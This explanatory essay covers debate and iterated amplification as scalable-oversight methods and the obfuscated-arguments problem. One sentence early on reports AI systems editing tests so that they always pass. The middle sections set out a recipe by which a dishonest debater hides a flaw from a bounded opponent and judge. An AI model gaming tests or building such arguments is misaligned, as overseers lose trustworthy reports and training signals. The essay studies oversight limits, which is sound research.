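# Debate and iterated amplification after the obfuscated-arguments critique

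## How debate and iterated amplification are meant to work

Debate and iterated amplification are two methods for training AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided. Both belong to scalable oversight, the family of methods that let a limited supervisor give accurate feedback on such work. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge, who knows less than either of them, decides who wins. In iterated amplification, a model learns to imitate a person assisted by copies of the current model, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. Both methods depend on decomposition, sometimes called factored cognition or problem factorization, which means splitting a question into subquestions whose answers settle it.

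### The supervision problem

A machine-learning system needs a training signal, some way of scoring what it produces. In Go, the rules supply the score. For labelling photographs, a person can do the task or judge the attempt. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or designing a city's transit system. One person cannot do such a task, or take in enough of it to judge someone else's attempt. Long-run results would eventually distinguish a good transit design from a bad one, but each data point would take ten years.

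*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a more everyday case from software as its running example. An AI system submits a large pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a program. Training requires judging a great many of these. An expert can't read every line of them all, and will end up rewarding code that only looks right if they skim. The usual shortcut is a proxy, such as whether the automated tests pass, but models learn to exploit proxies. According to Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, AI systems often cheat in even slightly misconfigured coding environments, for instance by editing the tests so that they always pass.

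### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "whoever said the most useful true thing".
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

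"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing a holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would pick it. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater expects that no further statement will change the judge's mind, and resigns. Each reply attacks the one before it, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches, the summer temperatures and the month. A debater who changes answers halfway through, for example to Hawaii, has conceded.

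A debate about the pull request works the same way. One debater wrote the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns a wrong value on a certain input, and the coder traces the function on that input. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library function, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version of the library from the one documented. This is a subclaim, one of the smaller claims into which a debater splits a larger one, and the judge can look it up quickly without having read the pull request.

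During training, a model plays this game against a copy of itself many times, and a second model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts so that people need not read every debate. After training, a user can ask a question and take the answer without running a debate. The training is meant to make honest answers win. Irving and colleagues based this on one claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they said that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. Neither debater is assigned a false answer to defend, and both may argue for the same answer if both think it is true.

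In a small experiment, a program that recognises handwritten digits served as judge and saw only six pixels of each image, while two debaters saw the whole digit. One debater argued for the true label and the other for a false label that it had to name in advance, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time on six random pixels and 88.9% of the time on six that the debaters chose. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. Honesty therefore had an advantage in this game, but the debaters could mislead only by choosing which real pixels to reveal, whereas debaters who argue in sentences can also invent evidence.

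### The PSPACE result

The theoretical case for debate comes from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program H that runs quickly, in time polynomial in the length of the question, and outputs yes or no. By itself H can settle only easy questions. If a model may hand H a proposed solution to check, the two together can settle the harder class NP: a completed sudoku is quick to verify even when the puzzle was slow to solve. Debate adds an opponent. Given a question q, Alice offers a statement x, Bob offers an objection y, and the answer is yes exactly when

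∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which reads "there is an x such that, for every y, H says yes". Alice needs a move that survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it has to run.

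Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can do this. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below 2³⁰⁰ and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is false, at least one of the counts for the halves must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half, Bob picks again, and after 300 rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to check that the counts add up in each round and test whether the last number is prime.

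Bob's task is much harder. To pick the false half each time, he needs the true counts. For numbers of n binary digits, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps, which here is about 10⁴⁵, more than any computer will ever perform. The theorem still holds because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and restricts only the judge. Irving and colleagues offered it as an analogy and did not expect trainable models to solve every problem in PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats the same assumption as a defect to repair, since an honest debater may have to simulate an exponential number of steps.

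The judge can do even less work than the 2018 theorem required. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that, for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Alice writes out a whole computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge reads 23 bits. This result also assumes all-powerful debaters.

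### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification has no contest in it. Call the person H and the model X. H receives a question and may put subquestions to several copies of X before answering. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for this team of one person and several copies. X then learns to predict the team's answers without the team's help. Four processes run side by side:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's assistance, and the system records every subquestion and every final answer.
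2. A second model, H′, learns from those records to imitate how H splits questions and combines the replies.
3. H′ takes H's place and, with copies of X, answers many more questions.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

At the start X answers at random, so H works mostly alone and X learns the simple answers H can give. H can then split slightly harder questions into simple ones, and X learns to answer the harder questions too. The team is always slightly more capable than the model that is imitating it.

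One of their test tasks shows how X improves in stages. The model receives a fixed shuffle of 64 items and must find where an item ends up after 32 repetitions of the shuffle. Two repetitions take two look-ups. Four repetitions are two repetitions done twice, so once X can do two, the team can do four by querying X twice. After five stages of doubling, X can find the answer for 32 repetitions directly, without splitting the problem.

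X learned five tasks of this kind nearly as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It consulted its teacher between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct examples. But the teacher was a hand-written program that could always split the question. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that such experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, and critics later argued that people cannot do this for many hard problems.

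OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says the person must be able to do two things. The first is to break a piece of a task into smaller pieces. For example, "defend a collection of servers and routers" can be split into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The second is to do the smallest pieces directly, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Christiano and colleagues argued that the splitting need not be efficient. If ten copies of the model X working together do 10% better than one, their joint answer is still worth imitating.

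If every step of this process worked perfectly, the model would approach an ideal that researchers call HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can put subquestions to copies of herself, who can do the same with further copies, until the questions are small enough to answer without help. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, applied the idea to the holiday question in an interview with Daniel Filan. One copy looks up flight prices, another climates, and another travel restrictions, and the person at the top chooses. Nobody could assemble that many copies of a person, but HCH serves as a standard for what a good answer would be, on the theory that a tree made up entirely of people trying to help will give answers that people can trust.

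*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, lists three conditions that seem necessary but may not be sufficient for the training loop to reach that ideal. First, the imitation step must reproduce the overseer's behaviour without introducing aims the overseer does not share. Second, the delegation step must not introduce such aims either. Third, at least some people must be able to solve arbitrarily hard problems given enough assistants, memory and time.

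### The tree behind both schemes

HCH and the set of arguments behind a debate are both trees. The main question is at the top, with a line down to each of its subquestions, which split in the same way. If every question splits into ten and the splitting stops after three levels, the tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 nodes. The bottom 1,000 are leaves, which are questions small enough for a person to settle directly.

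HCH answers every node. Amplification aims at the same result without running the whole tree at once. Each round of training performs one level of splitting, and X has already learned to answer the levels below. A debate passes through only four nodes: the main question, one subclaim, one subclaim of that, and one leaf. With six levels there would be a million leaves, and a debate would still reach only one of them. With q subclaims per claim and d levels, the work needed to explore the whole tree grows as qᵈ.

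In debate, the judge can learn about a whole argument tree by checking one leaf in a thousand, because a debater chooses which leaf to check. A leaf picked at random would be of little use. As Barnes explained to Filan, one debater has the tree in its head, and the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf. If the walk ends at a sound leaf, that is evidence for the whole tree, since the opponent had an incentive to find a flawed one. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the opponent is at finding flaws.

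Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. They pointed out that the two schemes correspond to equivalent definitions of PSPACE: debate to what players can decide in a game of polynomial length, and amplification to what a program can compute by recursion of polynomial depth. In practice, the schemes differ mainly in who chooses the subquestions. In amplification, a person, or a model imitating one, has to think of the right subquestions, and an independent copy of X with no position to defend answers each of them. In debate, the opponent chooses them, and a debater trying to win answers.

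A strong opponent is useful when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to find the right ones. For example, to find the best of 1,000 holiday destinations with a judge who can compare any two, amplification needs about ten levels of pairwise comparison. In debate, two statements are enough, because Alice names the best destination and Bob loses when he cannot name a better one. Irving and colleagues added that amplification could have the same advantage if its designers trained an adversary to ask the subquestions.

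### Completeness and soundness

Theorists judge a debate protocol, meaning the rules for the debaters and the judge, by two guarantees.

Completeness is the guarantee that an honest debater with a correct answer can win. If the pull request is correct, Alice can answer Bob's objections to any function until the debate reaches a fact the judge can confirm.

Soundness means that a debater with a wrong answer cannot reliably win. Suppose the code loses every order placed on 29 February. No matter how Alice defends it, Bob can steer the debate to the faulty date check, where the judge will see the error.

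A judge can trivially achieve perfect completeness by approving everything, or perfect soundness by rejecting everything. Lacking soundness is the worse failure, because it rewards the model for lying during training, whereas lacking completeness penalizes good work and makes the protocol useless. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the judge to accept a correct answer with probability at least c and a wrong one with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it. This must hold whatever the dishonest debater does and however long it computes. Any fixed gap between c and s is enough, because repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens it.

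In the 29 February example, soundness depends on Bob finding the date check, which he always will if he has unlimited computing power. A debater with limited computing power may face an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument known to contain a flaw that neither side can find with the computation available. If the flaw is in one leaf of the small tree above, Bob can only guess which branch to follow at each step, and he has a one in a thousand chance of reaching it.

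## The 2020 finding that a false argument can hide its flaw from both debaters

Researchers at OpenAI ran into false arguments whose flaws neither side could find in 2019, while testing debate with human debaters. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compared the supervision problem to hiring a physicist. A customer who knows no physics and pays according to how good each answer looks will end up paying for lazy and wrong answers. Rules that led a lay judge to reliably reward honest experts might, in similar form, work for training AI systems. But if dishonest debaters could win under every set of rules, debate would probably fail with systems that know far more than their judges.

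### Physics puzzles and lay judges

Each debate had two debaters who understood the physics and a judge who did not. One debater defended the correct answer and had to be honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and could use any tactic. (In the 2018 game, neither debater has an assigned side.) The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful understanding but little calculation. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level will rise, fall or stay the same when the ice melts.

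A puzzle about slinkies worked badly. Videos show clearly how a slinky behaves, but none of the debaters could explain why, so they had no step-by-step argument to make.

At first the debaters exchanged free text, up to 350 characters at a time, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read the transcripts. The group planned to compare these judges' accuracy with that of people who had seen nothing and people who had read a single explanation for a right or wrong answer. It dropped this plan partly because the workers rushed. But even smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably reach the right answer.

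Barnes and colleagues then set a stricter target of judges picking the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes. A small statistical edge over a baseline would not have shown that honesty had a systematic advantage, and such an edge took a long time to measure. From then on the researchers mostly debated among themselves. They looked for a dishonest strategy that won, changed the rules to block it, and tried again.

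### Closing the loopholes

The dishonest debaters' simplest tactic was evasion. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The opponent asked what "density varying" meant and added a new question. After several such exchanges, a judge could not keep track of which objections had been answered. The group therefore had each debater support an answer with a few short claims and list objections to the other's claims. One disputed claim then became the topic of the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute.

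A dishonest debater could still win by breaking the problem down in the wrong way and then saying only true things within that breakdown, so that no single claim was open to attack. To stop one side from controlling the framework, the group had both debaters present their cases simultaneously. Later it added a standing question to each round about which answer was better given all the claims. An honest debater who could find no false claim could choose to debate that question and explain why the claims did not support the conclusion.

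Ambiguous words caused more trouble. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with its air. The ice alone does sink and displace more water, but the water spills over only if the total displacement of ice and air increases, and it doesn't. When the honest debater attacked one half of the argument, the opponent switched to the meaning that made that half true. Honest debaters often couldn't explain the switch to a judge in 250 characters.

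The group's remedy was cross-examination. The system saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which half of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it answers "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If its answers vary, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Human debaters could only approximate this, for example by replaying the debate from the ambiguous statement.

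In theory, cross-examination also lets debaters with unlimited computing power settle problems in NEXP, a class believed to be larger than PSPACE. A proof for a problem in NEXP may be exponentially long, provided someone can check it piece by piece.

Two further changes dealt with scoring:

- **Going in circles.** A dishonest debater who sometimes controlled where the debate went could keep returning to the same question, so that the debate never ended. Under the new rule, a debater pays a few points to choose the next claim. As Barnes explained to Filan, an honest debater who knows where the flaw is will recover the cost on reaching it, while someone attacking a sound argument keeps paying.
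- **Overconfidence.** Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the more accurate-looking forecast wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. The group switched to a scoring rule under which that debater gains slightly in those 98 cases, loses heavily in the other two, and comes out behind on average.

All these repairs help an honest debater who knows where the flaw in the opponent's argument is, but they do little for one who knows only that there is a flaw.

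### An argument that neither side could refute

In the 2019 work, Barnes had already run into such an argument while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, both jets must travel equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure. It seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt water further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the wrong step.

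The honest side could have told the judge about perpetual motion instead. But the judge would then have had to weigh two large arguments against each other, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

Irving, who had hired Barnes, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that Barnes had been finding and fixing flaws in quick succession until the group got stuck on this one. An honest debater would say that the argument was mush and probably had a flaw somewhere. The liar would answer that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point it out.

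In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that, as far as they could tell, they could construct a false argument of this kind, with a flaw neither debater could find, for every physics question they had been studying. These included questions about a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

### How to build one

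Barnes and Christiano gave a recipe, which is easiest to follow in logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks an unrelated statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, has a 50% chance of being true, and argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together, these two steps imply F. If A is false, the mistake is in step 1. If A is true, the mistake is in step 2, because F is false. Exactly one step is wrong, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. Alice then defends each step in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. She has four claims after two rounds and 1,024 after ten, with only one false claim in each case.

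To follow the recipe in physics, Alice makes a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right, is about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, and sounds like something an honest debater would say. Each time a false subclaim is not refuted, she can use it as an assumption in the rest of her argument. After enough repetitions, she is either defending something true or has enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

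Alice doesn't need to know where her own argument fails. If the debaters are copies of one model, it is important for her not to know, because if she did, Bob might know too.

### The exact conditions

An obfuscated argument, in the sense of Barnes and Christiano, is one whose conclusion both debaters know to be wrong, and which meets three conditions:

- A small number of flawed steps is enough to make it invalid.
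- It is too large for anyone to have a good chance of finding a flaw by wandering through it.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Some honest arguments resemble obfuscated ones because they are also long and a few mistakes would ruin them. The dishonest debater can claim that such an argument must contain an error somewhere, and that nobody can be expected to find it. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't. Examining a step will rarely help the judge tell the two apart, because every step in the honest argument is correct and so are almost all the steps in the obfuscated one.

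The honest debater's one possible defence is to convince the judge that any flaw in the honest argument would have been easy to find. The problem therefore arises only if this defence also fails. It may fail because the claim is untrue, because the honest debater doesn't know whether it is true, or because the debater knows it from experience that a layperson can't check. For example, someone who has solved many mechanics problems may feel that one approach is clean and another will get messy, but this feeling is hard to break down into claims for a judge.

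The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out for comparison were long, with around 30 claims when less than half of each tree was complete. At the bottom of the trees, the largest disagreement between the two sides was over whether a claim's probability was about 100% or 96%. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

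An expert's own reasoning may be much shorter than the argument needed to convince a lay judge. Experts use concepts that laypeople lack, and they trust those concepts partly because the concepts have worked before. An expert who has to rebuild the argument without them may find the longer version hard to check.

### The primality example

Factoring illustrates the difficulty, with odds that can be calculated exactly. Some tests can prove that a number is not prime without finding its factors. For example, if 91 were prime, 2 raised to the power 90 would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal that 91 is 7 × 13. Tests based on the same idea are fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer.

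Let N be the product of two different large primes. Alice, who is dishonest, claims that N is prime. She divides the range from 2 to the square root of N into ten intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor of N. If all ten subclaims were true, N would be prime. Nine of them are true, because N has exactly one prime factor below its square root.

Bob runs the test and knows that one of the ten claims is false. He can't tell which, because if he could reliably pick the interval containing the factor, he could factor N by dividing that interval into ten, picking again, and repeating until he reached the factor. So he guesses, with a 1 in 10 chance of being right. Alice divides the chosen interval into ten more, and he guesses again. His chance of still being on the right path is 1 in 100 after two levels and 1 in 1,000 after three. If he guesses wrong even once, he ends up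 in an interval with no factor, where everything Alice says is true.

Three levels are enough only for a small number. Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes from a famous factoring challenge. Narrowing the range of possible factors to a single candidate, by splitting it into ten intervals at each level, takes about 308 levels, and Bob's chance of reaching the factor is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸.

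Their version had only two subclaims, that no factor lies below some number X and that none lies above it, with X chosen so that both seem equally likely. They also let Alice attack Bob. Bob argues that the primality test is correct and gives a two-part proof: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test works. Alice replies, as Bob did about her intervals, that one of the parts must be wrong but she can't say which.

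Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate. The proof for a primality test is fairly short, and a judge could learn that finding a mistake in it is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number. If nobody has found a mistake, that counts in the proof's favour. They presented the physics puzzles as more troubling because they saw no such difference there between the honest and dishonest arguments.

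### Why an opponent's silence proves little

A debater can defend a claim by saying, "If there were a flaw, my opponent would point to it." This is a good argument when the opponent can find any flaw, as an optimal player always can, and Irving and colleagues proved their result for optimal play. When the opponent has to guess where the flaw is, the same argument gives almost no reason to believe the claim.

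Suppose a judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance of a flaw in Alice's argument, which has 1,000 leaves. Bob checks one leaf and finds it sound. If Bob could have found any flaw that existed, the judge can now be certain there is none. If Bob was guessing and at most one leaf is false, he would miss a flaw 999 times in 1,000, so the judge's estimate should fall only to about 49.97%. A judge who still declares Alice the winner whenever Bob fails will reward her in 999 out of 1,000 debates where her argument is false, and training will teach the model to produce more arguments like it.

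Repeating the debate does not solve Bob's problem, because he would need about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of guessing the false leaf, which is more work than checking all 1,000 leaves once. If the debaters can check everything, debate has no advantage. As Barnes and Christiano pointed out, both sides could write out their proofs in full and have a model trained to imitate a person check every step.

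Guessing works when a false conclusion requires many false leaves. If at least 300 of the 1,000 leaves would have to be wrong, ten guesses find a wrong one about 97% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough to search or if its conclusion would hold despite a few errors. They believed that many important decisions have no justification of either kind.

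Barnes and Christiano wrote that if the debaters can only run for polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, a large step down from PSPACE and NEXP. MA resembles NP, except that whoever checks the proof may also use random numbers. The proof has to be short enough for a debater to write down.

### Amplification has the same weakness

Iterated amplification has no dishonest debater, but someone still has to decide how to split each question. Suppose a person H wants to know whether N is prime and asks ten copies of the model X whether N has a factor in each of ten intervals. X can't factor N, but "no" is very likely the right answer for any one interval, so all ten copies answer "no". H combines the replies and wrongly concludes that N is prime, and X then trains on this mistake. If H had asked the copies to carry out the steps of a primality test, they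 could have answered every question correctly.

In a reply to a reader of *Debate update*, Barnes wrote that, in general, the amplification equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. The resulting tree of questions can produce a wrong answer while looking just like a good tree that produces a right one, and the only sure way to tell them apart may be to unpack the whole tree. Unlike a dishonest debater, H has no reason to look for bad decompositions, so they may be less frequent in amplification, but H also has no opponent to object when one occurs.

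Irving told 80,000 Hours he thought there was a good chance that any method of scalable oversight would run into this problem once models are too capable for people to supervise reliably. That includes constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. A model may be good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding evidence against it, even when the evidence against it should be decisive. A training method that rewards persuasion will then favour the wrong answer.

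### What the 2020 work established

Irving and others had raised the possibility years earlier that debaters might lack the computing power for perfect play. Barnes and Christiano's new observation was that people arguing in ordinary language could often create this difficulty on purpose, in a form that was hard to tell from honest argument. They called it a possibly important "quantitative limitation" for debate and amplification. In their view, debate may still let a judge verify arguments too large for an unaided person to understand, but those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

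Barnes's group had little evidence for how often the problem arises. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that they "haven't robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can construct such arguments in general. They had written a number of them, reviewed them, and judged that a person could get good at producing more. Barnes told a reader who asked that they had not systematically tried the arguments on other experts. She also admitted that some of the dishonest mechanics arguments looked a bit fishy to her, since arguments about energy are usually simpler. In quantum physics, which she did not know, she would have had no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. She still thought the problem made debate significantly less powerful than the group had hoped.

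Later theorists have stated the result more firmly. Li and colleagues credit Barnes with demonstrating that the debate protocols of the time would fail for debaters who are equally powerful but computationally bounded. This is a fair claim about worst cases, and the factoring example is enough to support it if factoring is hard. The example doesn't show that most questions people care about behave like factoring. The physics debates suggest that some do, but they don't show how many.

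Soundness is still possible despite the problem. A cautious judge could reject every long argument that a single hidden error would overturn, and Alice's claim that N is prime would then lose. But an honest debater who needed such an argument to defend a true answer would also lose. Barnes wrote in 2025 that this was why she had always thought of obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem. She added that she did not think prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed in response to the problem, solved the original examples.

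## The case that hard problems cannot be broken into checkable parts

A debater facing an obfuscated argument already has a tree of subclaims but loses because they cannot find the false one. Other researchers doubt that people can even draw up a usable tree for most hard problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised that objection with Christiano in 2018. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, raised it again in 2022 in a post he counted among his "uncharitable rants".

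Their case contains three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that groups of people are bad at dividing up unfamiliar intellectual work. The second is that a scheme meant for every problem fails if even one necessary piece cannot be divided. The third is that a successful division may still produce a system that is unsafe, even though everyone in it means well, or too weak to be worth building.

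Amplification has to break problems into small pieces because a developer can collect many training examples of what a person does in ten minutes or a day, but very few of what a person does in a year. So each person in the scheme, or each model imitating that person, works briefly, passes on the rest, and never sees most of what the others do. Wentworth calls HCH, the ideal tree of people consulting copies of themselves, an infinite bureaucracy.

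### What working life suggests

Wentworth thinks anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people has seen that dividing a problem among people works badly. For example, a business owner who needs a contract but doesn't know the law must rely on a lawyer who doesn't know what the business wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also a lawyer would usually write a much better contract than the two of them together. He saw this at a start-up, where a product designer who could also write code did far better than a designer working with an engineer. He argues that people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries but have found no general solution.

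A commenter on Wentworth's post, who had worked on hardware that used lasers, described why the parts of such a project can't be handled separately. The best fix for a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and the best fix for a chip problem was sometimes to realise that the team had misread the customer's requirements. Ten people could design such a product, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until they all knew much the same things, and a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed.

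Another commenter offered companies as the obvious counterexample, pointing to firms backed by Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups. Their value when they are sold or go public rises roughly in line with the number of employees, and nearly all of those worth over $100 million had more than 100 staff. Wentworth replied that high valuations lead to hiring more than hiring leads to high valuations, and recalled that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. His better point was that a hundred people obviously get more done in a month than one person does. Factored cognition has to get good results without any one person doing a large share of the thinking. The size of successful companies is no evidence that this is possible, since their staff stay for years and can talk to each other whenever they like.

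A tree made of copies of one person would avoid some of the causes of inefficiency in offices. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about alignment, observed that economists' explanations of inefficient firms all assume that people have different interests, which copies would not. Wentworth answered that colleagues who want the same thing still have to find out how much their requests burden each other. He had seen plenty of coordination problems at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing. One commenter described a shared house in the early pandemic where the residents spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaways and walks. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. Even though they all trusted each other to report honestly, the charge prevented most of the arguing. Dai was not persuaded that this matters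 for HCH, because a tree with unlimited free labour can handle a lot of time-consuming explanation.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, added that an organisation built from one model has to develop a good working method only once, whereas a company has to teach its method to every employee. Wentworth accepted this but said that if the whole scheme depends on it, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test such methods on people now. Shah also thought that size might help. If each copy can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate an organisation with 2¹⁰⁰ members, which could use strategies that no human bureaucracy can. Wentworth saw no reason to expect this, because the bureaucracies he knows of get worse as they grow.

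Human organisations are therefore good evidence that passing on context takes a lot of effort, even among people who agree. We can infer little from them about how much effort it would take copies of one model that have practised a method together, because no organisation is made up of such copies.

### Ought's experiments

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, set out to test factored cognition on people. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a relay held with Ought's help between September and November 2018, in which 103 volunteer programmers took part. They worked on problems from Project Euler, an online collection of puzzles that need both mathematical insight and working code. One problem is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and code editor, then handed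 over to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

The volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a one-line bug that nobody could find in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

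A participant told Wentworth that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought the result confirmed what he had already learned from companies. But the data don't support such a firm conclusion. The 48 hours were spread over 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes each, which is about what one programmer might have needed alone, and 15 of the chains had five players or fewer. Most problems never got enough time for a slower method to succeed. Goldhaber and Evans didn't rigorously compare the results with solo work, and they thought that players might improve with practice. Goldhaber later wrote that not much could be concluded about the larger question.

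The relay was also a chain rather than a tree of separate subquestions, so players inherited everything earlier players had left. Like Wentworth, some optimists were not very surprised that it failed. Before anyone had played, Shah predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would to solve one hard problem. He said afterwards that he would have been much more hopeful if turns had lasted 30 minutes.

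Debate judges only have to check an argument that someone else has written, whereas participants in the relay had to find an answer together. Ought (2020) tested this kind of checking in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, using film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, along with a small tree of subclaims and supporting quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined each step. Each judge then saw one step, without the review or the rest of the tree, and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and a claim was accepted only if all its steps passed.

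| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The method rarely accepted a false claim, but it rejected more than half of the true ones. Ought chose the cut-offs for passing a step separately for each row, after seeing the data. With other cut-offs, the accuracy of the full trees fell to 59% or 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. The experts had also picked claims that suited trees of this size, so the test favoured the method.

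The mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which judges found convincing. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, one of them a college graduate. A reader of the whole review would have understood that, but the second expert could not show it in a 200-character quotation because the evidence was scattered through the text. Some true claims failed for the same reason. A review can make it clear that a film is good by describing several scenes, without stating it in any one sentence.

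Ought expected larger trees to cope better with such cases but had not demonstrated this, since it found no clear difference between trees with subclaims and trees without them. The experiment therefore modestly supports the pessimists' case by showing that, even in a one-page text, some evidence persuades only when a reader takes it in as a whole. It does not establish how a tree with five or ten levels would perform.

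### When one piece will not split

Wentworth grants that some work divides well, such as making cars on a production line or producing interchangeable goods in competitive markets. He is also much more optimistic about splitting problems in mathematics than in anything that involves the real world. But he doubts that people can split problems well in general. To align powerful AI by decomposition, they would have to split the problem, then split each part, and so on, and a single part that they cannot split without missing a crucial consideration could ruin the result. If each part has a 99% chance of splitting well and failures are independent, the chance that every part splits well is 37% for a project with 100 parts and below 1% for one with 500.

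In 2018, Yudkowsky suggested that inventing Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives, might be a problem that cannot be broken into such parts. He imagined workers who each live for one day, arrive knowing only arithmetic, and have time to learn algebra but not calculus. A second derivative can be compared to acceleration, but he knew of no comparison that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in an engineering design. He could not see how any number of these workers would invent the method by passing notes.

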